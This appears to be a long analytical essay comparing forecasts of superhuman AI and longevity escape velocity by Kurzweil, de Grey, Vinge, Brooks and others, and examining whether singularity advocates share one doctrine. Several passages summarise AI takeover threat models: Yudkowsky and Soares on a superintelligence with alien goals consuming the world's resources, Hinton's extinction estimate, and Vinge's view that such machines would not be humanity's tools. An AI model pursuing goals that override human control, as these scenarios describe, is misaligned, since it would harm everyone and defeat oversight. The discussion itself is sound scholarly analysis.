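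The new test is harder to apply because nobody has listed the thousands of fields or said how well a machine must do in each. In remarks quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, Kurzweil seems to have a third event in mind. He expects things that "remind us of AGI" in 2026, doubts that they will convince people, and thinks that by 2029 "everyone will accept it". That is a forecast about opinion, and some philosophers will refuse to accept that a machine has AGI whatever it can do.

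Kurzweil likes to contrast his date for human-level AI with the verdict of a Stanford conference that met to discuss his prediction, but his accounts of the verdict vary. He told Worth that the experts expected it to take hundreds of years, "if ever", and that a quarter of them thought human-level AI would never come. He told Science Friday that everybody agreed it would come, in a hundred years on average. In a March 2025 talk, which *Ray Kurzweil* (2025) transcribes, he said about 80% agreed. If a quarter did say "never", they rejected the plausibility of human-level AI and not only his date for it, and some of his accounts leave these opponents out.

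In October 2024, Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who founded Singularity University with Ray Kurzweil, asked him why the singularity should take until 2045 if machines match people in 2029. According to the transcript in *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil answered that he was talking about people, who by 2045 would have merged with AI and expanded their intelligence a millionfold. He also rejected the idea that AI would improve itself explosively in a very short time, and said that growth would be exponential throughout. So he expects superintelligence without the sudden intelligence explosion that many other advocates predict, which explains the sixteen-year gap between his two dates.

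The Lifeboat Foundation summary gives a thousandfold gain by 2035. A further thousandfold gain by 2045 would take about ten doublings in ten years, and Kurzweil told Science Friday that cloud computing doubles in speed every year for the same money. The dates are therefore consistent with one another. But while engineers can measure a computer's speed, no scale can show that a person has become a million times more intelligent, so people in 2045 may find it difficult to agree on whether Kurzweil was right.

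### Kurzweil's dates for escape velocity

Kurzweil has changed his forecasts for the human body more than his forecasts for machines. In 2009 he claimed that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty. He turned 76 in 2024, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter, says of his claim that "this doesn't seem to have worked out".

In early 2024 Ray Kurzweil told the podcaster Joe Rogan that longevity escape velocity would come "in five years, by 2029", according to The Independent's *Google’s AI prophet fast tracks singularity prediction*, and he gave the same year at the South by Southwest festival. In a piece for Fortune he wrote that the most diligent and informed people would reach it by around 2030, and that medicine would largely overcome disease and ageing by the end of the 2030s. His 2024 book also gives 2030, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil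 Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), and suggests that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born. That June he told Science Friday it would happen between 2029 and 2035, and he repeated the range in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*.

By March 2025 Kurzweil was saying "around 2032". He said "roughly 2032" in a lecture that October, which MIT News covered in *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, and he was still saying 2032 in 2026.

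In early 2024 he predicted escape velocity in five years, and in mid-2026 he predicted it in about six, in 2032. He may not have pushed the date back, because 2032 is the midpoint of the range he gave in June 2024, and he may have replaced the range with its midpoint. If he predicts 2035 when 2029 arrives, the date is receding.

He is also vague about who will reach escape velocity, sometimes referring to "we" and sometimes to people who are diligent about their health. He told his MIT audience that the gains would start with the most diligent. Some unusually healthy and well-treated people might pass the threshold many years before the average person, and this would be hard to notice, because nobody can check an estimate of one person's remaining life expectancy until that person dies.

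His 2026 reasoning includes one claim that people can check soon. In The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?*, he says computers will generate millions of possible treatments for each problem and test them on simulated humans, and that this "will be happening by 2030". He thinks researchers will be able to go through all the possibilities two years later. If regulators still require ordinary trials in 2030, with real patients and years of follow-up, his route to 2032 will already be in doubt.

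Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, points out that the forecast in the title is not a promise of immortality, since people would still die from accidents, violence and some infections. Gefen also reports that most work on the biology of ageing is still limited to cell studies, animal trials or preliminary human research, and that scientists are far from convinced.

### De Grey's dates and probabilities

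De Grey is unusual among the advocates because he has attached probabilities to particular years. In 2004 he wrote for the BBC that all parts of his repair programme should be working in mice within ten years and might take only another ten to work in people, which implied a date of about 2024. In 2011 he told Reuters that there was a 50% chance of bringing ageing under decisive medical control within 25 years or so, or by about 2036. In 2021 he gave a 50% chance of reaching longevity escape velocity by 2036.

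The first of these dates has passed, but it was closer to a best case than to an even bet, so it can't be compared directly with the other two. Between 2011 and 2021 his even-odds date hardly moved. This is a better record of consistency than de Grey's critics might expect, and it contradicts the complaint that the cure for ageing is always 25 years away. In 2021 it was fifteen years away. (The wording of the event did change, from control of ageing to escape velocity.)

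De Grey has also said in interviews that there is at least a 10% chance of not reaching escape velocity for a hundred years. Combined with his even odds for 2036, this puts roughly 40% of his probability between the late 2030s and the early twenty-second century, a spread that the 2036 date alone doesn't show. Almost no one else in the table gives probabilities for two different dates.

But he makes his dates depend on funding. This is reasonable, since laboratories need money, but it gives him an excuse for any delay. Others could test the forecast fairly only if he said in advance how much money would be enough.

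Kurzweil usually says that escape velocity will arrive by 2032, while de Grey gives it an even chance by 2036, so they disagree about timing by more than the four years between their dates. Kurzweil relies on AI to get there, whereas de Grey built his case on repairing the damage of aging. If AI progress stalled, most of de Grey's argument would still stand, but most of Kurzweil's would not.

### Vinge and Moravec

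Vinge mentioned a complaint by the writer Charles Platt that for thirty years AI enthusiasts had been predicting success within the next thirty. To avoid doing the same, Vinge named fixed years, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He didn't give a probability for that range, so a reader could take it as anything from 80% to 95%.

Vinge also said in advance what people should see if his forecast was wrong, which few forecasters in this field have done. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work that further improvements required.

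Vinge stood by 2030 in *The Singularity* (2008), "assuming we avoid showstopping catastrophes". In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), he kept the schedule and called the singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome for the relatively near future. His range therefore applies only to futures without a nuclear war or a comparable disaster, and he gave no probability for reaching such a future. He died in 2024, six years before the end of his range.

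In 1988, Moravec projected that computers powerful enough for roughly human performance would be available by 2010, as Vinge recounted in 2008. In 1998, he expected computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s. The later forecast was for a machine costing about $1,000. The biggest computers always reach a given level of power long before cheap ones do, so the gap of at least a decade between the dates does not necessarily mean that he had pushed his forecast back.

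Vinge reports that most of the specialists at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw computing power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people believed, in which case computers could be short by a factor of ten billion. Moravec expected robots to begin evolving into new artificial species around 2030 to 2040.

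### Company heads and researchers

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 was extreme in 1999. He kept that date while many others revised theirs, and he told BBC Science Focus that it was "now starting to look like a conservative view". TIME notes that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading researchers on neural networks, used to think human-level AI would take much longer and have since changed their minds. Hinton said in 2023 that he had once expected it to take 30 to 50 years or more, but he now gave a range of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

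Musk's dates are the earliest and have already changed. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. Kurzweil has since cited Musk's date for AGI as 2026. Altman's forecast of superintelligence in a "few thousand days", from an essay of September 2024, is much less precise. If the phrase means two to four thousand days, the range is early 2030 to late 2035, and he added that it might take longer. In July 2026 he said that the singularity had begun, but he was not claiming that the superintelligence he had forecast had arrived.

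In an October 2024 essay, Amodei linked the forecasts of superintelligence and radical life extension. He thought AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields could arrive as early as 2026, and that it might then compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He listed a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 among the possible results. If the AI arrived in 2026, that doubling would come between 2031 and 2036, close to Kurzweil's and de Grey's dates for escape velocity. But Amodei allowed that the AI could take much longer, which would also delay the medical advances.

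Hassabis has changed his forecasts less than Musk and stated them more precisely than Altman. In 2025 he estimated that AGI was five to ten years away and gave about even odds of it arriving by 2030. His standard for AGI is demanding, because the system must have every cognitive ability that people have, including the ability to invent new science.

In the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018), Goertzel put human-level AI less than ten years away because he thought researchers probably already had the core algorithms and only needed to connect them in different ways. Marek Rosa, the head of the AI company GoodAI, declined on the same occasion to predict either three years or thirty, but was confident that it "can happen any day". Rosa's answer may better reflect what anyone knew in 2018.

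### Critics with dates and critics without

Brooks has given more dates than most advocates. In 2008 he strongly suspected that machines with humanlike thought and consciousness would not arrive before 2030. In 2017 he told IEEE Spectrum that it would take well over 100 years, and perhaps many hundreds. A year later he said that humanlike intelligence may arrive by 2200 and that machines in 2029 would be only as smart as a mouse, according to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018).

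Between 2008 and 2017 Brooks's dates moved later, while many other people's moved earlier. His moved later partly because he changed the event he was predicting. The magazine had asked about computers "as capable as the brain", and he rewrote the question to be about computers or robots "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans". Someone who believes a machine will do nearly all intellectual work by 2035 could still agree with Brooks, because the machine might not be conscious. A mouse is also an awkward comparison, because a language model can write an essay but can't find its way around a kitchen with its own body and brain, as a mouse can.

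Brooks has firmer grounds for his pessimism about uploading. In an essay on robotics and AI, he describes a thirty-year effort by hundreds of people to understand a worm with 302 neurons. A project to simulate the worm from the bottom up was, by its own account, not yet halfway there. The human brain has about 100 billion neurons. Brooks suggested that uploading was at least a couple of centuries away.

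Marcus disagrees with the advocates mainly about dates and methods. In 2017 he thought current techniques were too weak for language and common sense, but he expected more powerful ones eventually and said that the sky would then be the limit. LeCun takes a similar view of language models. In October 2024 he said that the kind of system he wanted to build instead would take years, if not a decade, to get working. That forecast would have made him an enthusiast by the standards of 2008, but people now call him a sceptic because they compare it with the earlier dates given by Musk and Altman.

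The philosopher Alfred Nordmann gave no date. His *Singular Simplicity* (2008) calls the story of the singularity "sweeping, dramatic, simple" and wrong. A critic who thinks the reasoning behind a date is bad doesn't have to offer a better one, but without a date nobody can score Nordmann's accuracy, whereas Brooks risked being proved wrong.

### The nine answers of 2017

For its June 2017 issue, IEEE Spectrum asked Kurzweil, Brooks, Hanson, Bostrom, Marcus and four others the same questions. Seven of the nine indicated when they expected computers to be as capable as the brain. Kurzweil said 2029 and Marcus said 20 to 50 years. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who directs an AI laboratory in Switzerland, said "soon", because the price of computing was falling about tenfold every five years, though his argument was about cheap devices with the raw power of a brain. Bostrom said human-level AI within a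 small number of decades "seems credible". Martine Rothblatt, who founded a transhumanist movement, said only that it would come in the 21st century. Hanson and Brooks gave the latest dates.

The remaining two gave no date. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, said that caring, empathy and ingenuity might elude machines for a long time. Carver Mead, a professor emeritus at Caltech, answered only the question about qualms. He said that people have always predicted that new technology would end society, and that it never has. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only people in a society that has survived can make that observation.

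How worried the respondents were had little to do with when they expected the machines to arrive. Kurzweil expected them soon and thought people could stay safe by merging with them. Brooks expected them in a century or more and had no qualms either, because he thought the world would have changed too much by then for anyone to imagine. Hanson also expected a long wait, but he compared the change to the arrival of farming or industry and said that anyone without qualms wasn't paying attention. Rothblatt thought there would be no market for a bad robot. Bostrom worried that engineers might not find a way to control machines as they became more intelligent, and Marcus worried more about machines having too much power than about their being too smart.

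Futurism's summary of the answers, *Experts Weigh in on AI and the Singularity* (2017), reported that Brooks estimated 50 to 100 years, but he had given that range for machines as intelligent and conscious as *dogs*. It also placed Hanson's answer in the 21st century and left out his estimate of two to four centuries. It concluded that nobody disputed the most important point, that the singularity was coming and was closer than people thought, although at least two of the nine experts had said nearly the opposite.

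### What they expect to happen afterwards

Kurzweil expects humans to merge with AI in stages. He told an MIT audience that in the 2030s, robots the size of molecules will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to the cloud. He expects people to think with the extra capacity much as they now use a phone, but without noticing which thoughts come from the brain and which from the cloud. He also expects that people will eventually back up their minds as they now back up their files. He accepts that AI is dangerous but believes protective measures will improve along with the threats.

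Kurzweil predicts that machines will become expert in thousands of fields in 2029, but that people won't fully merge with them until 2045. For up to sixteen years, machines that outdo people would exist alongside people who haven't caught up. The merger can keep people safe only if nothing goes badly wrong in the meantime. That period looks manageable if growth is smoothly exponential, as Kurzweil believes, but someone who expects an intelligence explosion will think the merger comes too late.

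Brooks rejects Kurzweil's date, but in 2008 he predicted much of the same outcome. He expected people to merge with their robots before any separate superhuman intelligence appeared, and thought people would always stay slightly ahead of the robots by putting the new technology in their own bodies.

In 1993 Vinge predicted a darker outcome, with dangers beyond extinction. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He imagined human-equivalent minds serving as components in larger systems, some so single-minded that people today would put them in a mental hospital. He later became more hopeful but kept his dates. By 2010 he suggested that the machines might want to keep ordinary humans as an "all-purpose backup" in case of disaster. He also thought that people who gradually enhanced their own intelligence might guide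 what followed.

Hanson bases his forecast on economics. If engineers can copy human minds into computers, the copies will be cheaper than people and will take almost every job. Factories can make more computers quickly, so the economy might double every month. People would have to retire, but they would own most of the capital, which would grow as fast as the economy. Hanson concludes that people would "collectively" get very rich, but anyone who lived on wages and owned no capital would lose their income and gain nothing from the growth. His forecast also requires the emulated minds to keep respecting human property, even though they would do almost all the work and think much faster than their owners.

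Schmidhuber expects little competition for the Earth because he thinks most advanced AIs will leave for space, which has far more energy and materials. He expects them to spread through the galaxy within a few million years. Rothblatt expects computerised versions of dead people to insist that they are still alive and to hope for new bodies.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares decline to say when superintelligence will arrive but are almost certain that it would wipe out humanity. They compare this to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water without being able to predict the path of each molecule. Because developers train modern AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, they cannot choose exactly what goals the systems end up with. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with even slightly alien goals would use the world's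 matter and energy in ways that leave no room for people, and that humanity would have no chance to learn from the mistake.

Their claim is conditional on someone building the machine with current methods, so it includes neither a likelihood nor a date. Unlike most forecasts in the table, it would not be proved wrong if 2050 passed without superintelligence. Evidence about how weaker systems behave can make it more or less credible, but a direct test would require somebody to build the machine, which they say would kill everyone. They want governments to stop anyone from trying, and if governments succeed, the prediction will never be tested directly.

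Hinton also fears that superintelligent machines will cause human extinction, but he is less certain, putting the chance at 10 to 20% within 30 years. His estimate combines the chance that the machines are built with the chance that they then kill everyone, so it isn't directly comparable with a claim about what would happen if they were built.

### Who goes on record

The people who name dates in public aren't a fair sample of those who have thought about the question. In 2018, the writer Martin Ford asked 23 AI researchers and entrepreneurs for a date, and he reported their responses in his book *Architects of Intelligence*. Five refused to guess even after he pressed them, and many said the path was too uncertain. Most of the other 18 would only answer anonymously. Kurzweil and Brooks let him use their names, and they gave the earliest and latest dates, 2029 and 2200.

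Axios opened its story about the book with those two forecasts. Anyone who collected only the attributed forecasts from Ford's interviews would have found two dates 171 years apart and missed the people whose forecasts fell in between. Surveys that promise anonymity are more likely to include them.

Journalists also return to the same few people. Kurzweil repeated his 2029 date in many interviews between 2024 and 2026, but these count as one forecast. Agreement between different people may also be weaker evidence than it seems. TIME reports that Kurzweil's books inspired some of the researchers who now lead the field, including Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, to work on AI. If those researchers now give dates near his, part of the agreement may come from having read the same books.

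Company heads see their own systems before outsiders do, but they also have investors to persuade and staff to recruit, and predicting an early date helps with both. A roboticist who has spent decades getting machines to grasp objects may lean toward later dates. Nobody can correct for these influences by adjusting every forecast by a fixed number of years, and a date alone gives readers little help in deciding how much to discount it.

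## Whether the advocates share one doctrine

Critics often treat the advocates of superintelligence and radical life extension as followers of a single doctrine. If the advocates do share one, a single good objection could undermine all their forecasts, and their agreement with one another provides little additional evidence. Critics have to answer each theory separately if the advocates hold several.

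### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a 2007 essay first published on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky divided discussions of the singularity into at least three schools. Each has a fairly modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

He called one school accelerating change and listed Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler as its advocates. Its core claim is that people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but change speeds up because technology feeds on itself. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive.

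Vinge is the only listed advocate of the event horizon school. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will be different in kind and stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. You would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move, and you would likewise have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do.

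Yudkowsky put himself and Good in the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. For example, people with computer implants in their brains would probably use their extra intelligence to design better implants. According to the strong claim, each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress would then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and reach superintelligence before meeting any physical limit.

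The three core claims are compatible. If technology accelerates, tools for improving intelligence will arrive sooner. If those tools work, their users can build better ones, and a world shaped by minds smarter than ours would be very strange.

The strong claims contradict one another. Extending Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, from 2007 to 2099 gives 46 doublings, a factor of about 70 trillion. If AI overtakes people in 2045, minds smarter than ours will be responsible for the last 27 doublings. Under the strong event horizon claim, nobody can know what those minds will do, including whether they will keep to the schedule. Under the strong explosion claim, they will move faster than the schedule, because two years is roughly how long human engineers take. And if the future after smarter-than-human AI is completely unpredictable, nobody can predict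 an explosion.

Advocates can avoid the contradiction by choosing one school, as Kurzweil has. He rejects a sudden explosion and expects growth to stay exponential. The contradiction appears when a critic attributes precise dates, an unknowable future and a runaway explosion to all advocates at once. Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the schools into "Singularity paste". He was even more annoyed by readers who heard about the idea third-hand and concluded that some nerds were expecting something huge and unspecified.

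His scheme is a little too tidy. Vinge gave dates for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which the event horizon claim allows, but he also speculated about what the machines would want afterwards, which the strong version of the claim rules out. That version is hard to defend anyway, since most people can predict that Deep Blue will beat them at chess even though they can't predict its next move.

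### Sandberg's nine definitions

Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature. Five mainly concern growth:

- Accelerating change is exponential or faster growth in technology, with the economy and society changing along with it.
- Self-improving technology means that better technology speeds up the development of better technology.
- An intelligence explosion happens when smarter systems make themselves smarter still.
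- The inflexion point is the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down.
- Infinite progress means that the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time.

Only one definition, the prediction horizon, concerns prediction, and it matches Vinge's school. The other three concern a change of regime. One is the emergence of superintelligence. Another is a phase transition to a new form of organisation, for instance when posthumans succeed humanity. The third is a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection brings bigger payoffs but makes the world less stable, until a crisis forces it to work differently. Sandberg also counts this one under growth, since growth causes the crisis.

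Sandberg agreed with Yudkowsky about the three main groupings and noted that Bostrom had distinguished them in 1998. Some of the smaller groupings matter too. People who expect an inflexion point think progress will slow down after the singularity, which is the opposite of an explosion. Superintelligence could also emerge without accelerating growth, because a machine that improves by the same amount every year will still surpass people eventually. Sandberg found few if any people who considered infinite progress plausible, yet the physicist Baird rejected this version when he said the singularity would never occur.

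People who choose the same definition can still disagree about scale and speed. The change might begin with one machine or a small group, or spread through the whole economy. It might happen at the speed of computers, hardware development, human life or history. Sandberg warned that writers often conflate things that would probably, but not necessarily, happen at the same time, and noted that even Vinge's 1993 essay uses several meanings.

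A broader definition can cover nearly everyone. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describe an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of this century. Both Kurzweil and someone who expects a disastrous accident in genetic engineering could accept that description, so agreeing on it hardly amounts to sharing a doctrine.

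### Nine advocates and five propositions

The table compares what nine advocates said about five propositions in the years shown. "Silent" means that an advocate's main arguments from those years don't depend on the proposition, though the advocate may have discussed it elsewhere.

| Advocate | Superhuman AI is possible | Its date can be predicted | Growth afterwards is explosive | The outcome is good by default | People now alive may escape ageing |
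|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Accepts | Accepts, roughly | Accepts | Rejects, since the machine must be docile | Silent |
| Moravec, 1988 to 1998 | Accepts | Accepts, from hardware trends | Partly, as robots soon evolve into new species | Accepts, if robots count as our descendants | Accepts, through uploading |
| Vinge, 1993 | Accepts, unless Searle or Penrose is right | Accepts, between 2005 and 2030 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts, in the best case |
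| De Grey, 2004 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Accepts |
| Kurzweil, 2005 to 2024 | Accepts | Accepts, to the year | Rejects a sudden explosion | Mostly accepts | Accepts |
| Yudkowsky, 2007 to 2025 | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects, if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods |
| Hanson, 2008 to 2017 | Accepts | Only very roughly | Accepts, for the whole economy | Mixed, since owners gain and wages collapse | Silent |
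| Bostrom, 2014 | Accepts | Only very roughly | Accepts as likely | Rejects | Accepts, if people keep control |
| Amodei, 2024 | Accepts | Only roughly | Rejects, because experiments take time | Rejects, since people must manage the risks | Accepts |

No two rows of the table are the same. The nearest thing to a common belief is that superhuman AI is possible. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) lists Moravec, Marvin Minsky, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Kurzweil as all arguing between 1988 and 1999 that AI would overtake human intelligence early in the 21st century. But Hawkins and Aaronson, both sceptics, also accepted in 2008 that machines could become more intelligent than people, so this belief doesn't separate the advocates from their critics.

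The advocates disagree most sharply about the outcome. Only Kurzweil and Moravec come close to saying that it will be good by default, and Moravec's version requires people to be happy with robots as their heirs. Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Kurzweil also hopes for great benefits, but a reader who believed him might want to hurry, whereas one who believed Muehlhauser and Salamon would want to solve the problem of control first.

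If there is a single doctrine, it is probably Kurzweil's, which sets a date for superintelligence and predicts a good outcome and an escape from ageing. Moravec is the only other person in the table who comes close to holding all of it.

The word "Singularitarian" has made the group look more united than it is. Mark Plus, who belonged to a group of technological optimists called the Extropians, defined it in 1991 as someone who believes the concept of a singularity. It later came to mean an activist or "friend of the Singularity" who tries to bring the event about. Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* of 2000 used it for people who thought the event was possible and beneficial and worked towards it. In 2005 Kurzweil applied it to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life.

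Vinge was a Singularitarian in the 1991 sense, but he was not working to bring about the Singularity, which he feared might kill everyone. Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop people from building superintelligence with current methods, so the activist definition he helped write fits him poorly. Anyone who uses that definition has already assumed that Singularitarians expect a good outcome.

### Rapture and apocalypse

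Zorpette, the IEEE Spectrum editor who attacked radical life extension in 2008, saw the singularity as a new form of an old wish to escape death. He described a "creed" in *Waiting for the Rapture* whose believers expect to upload their minds and move from one mechanical body or virtual paradise to another. Horgan also compared belief in the singularity to religion in the same issue of IEEE Spectrum.

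Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that Kurzweil calls the singularity our "destiny" and describes the spread of order through the universe as the purpose of technological change. He expects intelligence to spread from Earth, reorganising matter, until it fills the universe. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." The Kurzweil Library's *God in the Machine* summarises his forecast as minds that live forever in computers, bodies immune to disease and ageing, and an Earth that technology has turned into a paradise.

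The scholar of religion Robert Geraci developed this comparison into a detailed thesis in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He identified three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation in the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings to live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books on robotics and AI. In these books, people feel alienated because they learn slowly and die soon. The new world is one of computation, which Moravec called the Mind Fire, and people enter it by leaving their mortal bodies behind. Geraci and Robinson add a division between mind and body, which appears in the books as one between software and hardware. The texts they compare include Revelation, 1 Corinthians and the ancient Jewish works 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra.

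Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic Ai* (2010) also makes a causal claim, that belief in transcendent computers and uploading is the result of Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture. The resemblance alone doesn't establish this, because anyone who wants to defeat death will describe the present body as a problem and a future body as better, whether or not they have absorbed anything from Revelation. Evidence that particular religious writers influenced particular advocates would be better, and there may be some. Fisher and Severini report that Megan O'Gieblyn, who has written about religion and technology, found strong resemblances and a possible historical link to the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Sandberg also lists Teilhard as a proponent of the phase transition definition.

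The religious reading mainly covers Moravec and Kurzweil. De Grey's programme of medical repair doesn't require a new world or a soul that leaves the body. Hanson forecasts a labour market. Yudkowsky expects a kind of apocalypse, but one in which nobody is saved on the present path. Zorpette conceded that some versions "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff" and that the movement had become an array of competing hypotheses. He thought the idea of a conscious machine was central to all of them, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require consciousness.

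It is less clear what the religious parallel would imply about the forecasts if it were exact. Geraci suggests in *Engineering Prophecies* that it makes them less likely, because no apocalyptic vision has come true so far. That track record is a reasonable ground for suspicion of anyone who promises paradise within a lifetime, but the argument depends on treating Kurzweil's forecast as an apocalyptic vision. Geraci notes that Kurzweil and Moravec can point to technological achievements, which ancient prophets could not. If we class the forecast with predictions about computer hardware instead, the track record looks quite different.

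A common origin also doesn't show whether a claim is true. The astronomer Johannes Kepler believed that God had built the solar system according to geometrical harmonies. This belief led him to wrongly explain the spacing of the planets with a set of nested solids, but it later helped him find the correct law relating a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year. Astronomers had to check each claim against observations.

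Critics also disagree about which origin matters. Ali's *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* finds shortcomings in Geraci's account when the focus moves from religion alone to the connection between religion and race. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own language to Christian theology and early-to-mid-20th-century debates about determinism. Most ideas about the future have some religious ancestry, so tracing ideas to religious origins can be used against almost anyone.

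### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have made the most ambitious recent case for a single doctrine. Their 2024 paper groups transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. Transhumanists want technology to overcome basic human limits. Extropians and modern cosmists look forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space. Rationalists, a community around Yudkowsky, try to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruists try to do good as efficiently as possible, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

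Gebru and Torres try to explain why AI companies are building artificial general intelligence (AGI). DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, also addresses how AGI became a dominant goal in the field. They argue that much of the motivation comes from a moral outlook with roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the argument for a general audience. Eugenicists first tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. A second wave hoped to use new biotechnology, and Gebru and Torres see the wish to create superior posthuman beings as a continuation of that wave. They have some concrete evidence, such as the discussion in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* of raising human intelligence by selecting embryos.

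The thesis also explains why people in the table with opposite forecasts of the outcome seem to belong to the same conversation. Torres argued in Truthdig that AI's boosters and its doomers have common origins in the TESCREAL bundle. The investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks AI will be enormously beneficial, called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants much of this. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delaying it would cause deaths. But both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in voting, free criticism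 of rulers and equal laws. The parties rarely mention these beliefs because they take them for granted.

The five propositions in the table don't capture this kind of agreement, because most of them are about facts and the shared assumptions are partly about values. A reader who rejects the idea that our descendants should fill the galaxy disagrees with both Yudkowsky and Andreessen, and Gebru and Torres are right to point this out.

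Brennan objects that Torres treats people who believe one part of the bundle as if they believed all of it. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist or wanting to settle space. Brennan also argues that Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts. Someone who thinks AI might cause extinction in 30 years will worry about AI whatever they think about the distant future, and someone who thinks it won't will worry more about climate change.

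A more careful version of the thesis survives this objection. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes TESCREAL as a set of "distinct but overlapping communities". Globaia, which has produced a guide to the 2024 paper, says that not everyone associated with the ideologies accepts all of them, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. In this version, Gebru and Torres are explaining why companies pursue AGI, and their explanation doesn't require every advocate to share a creed. But it provides very little evidence about whether the companies will succeed, since eugenicists and people with admirable values could each succeed or fail at building a working machine.

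The same divisions appear in studies of company leaders. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds that texts by AI executives express a belief that technology drives social change and is the best way to solve problems. It acknowledges that longtermism, a concern for humanity's distant future, leads some people to demand AGI and others to criticise it as a threat to human existence.

### One circle of people, and the surveys

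The advocates know one another. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of the singularity. His list, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, includes Good, Moravec, Minsky, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky. Thirteen of the 34 sent comments, Vinge replied, and the discussion continued for two weeks on the Extropians' email list. Most of the theorists in the table could therefore be reached through one mailing list before Kurzweil's first bestseller on the subject appeared.

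They also shared funding and conferences. The investor Peter Thiel donated to Yudkowsky's institute and de Grey's foundation, and invested early in DeepMind. The Singularity Summit, which began at Stanford in 2006, brought many of the same speakers together. A small circle with a few rich supporters can make an idea seem more widely held than it is, and people whose funders like a forecast may be slow to give it up.

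Hanson set up the 1998 exchange because he thought the idea of a singularity needed more criticism. He also invited the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, who were not part of any singularity movement. Thiel funded both Yudkowsky and DeepMind, but Yudkowsky now wants to stop the kind of work DeepMind does. The shared funding may explain why these people became prominent more than it explains what they believe.

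Fisher and Severini look for common ground in the advocates' assumptions about history. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and divide them into a strong group, who think this is inevitable, and a weak group, who think it is likely. Vinge claimed in 1983 that the singularity was more certain than the process that would bring it about. Bostrom is their example of the weak group because in 2009 he made the outcome conditional on technological trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible.

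Fisher and Severini then argue that the weak group depends on the strong one without admitting it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom avoided Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys in which AI experts estimated when human-level machines would arrive. Only 31% of the people contacted for the more recent survey answered it, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. People who take AGI seriously are more likely to attend such conferences and answer such a survey. Fisher and Severini argue that the surveys may therefore pass on singularitarian assumptions with "an air of scientific credibility".

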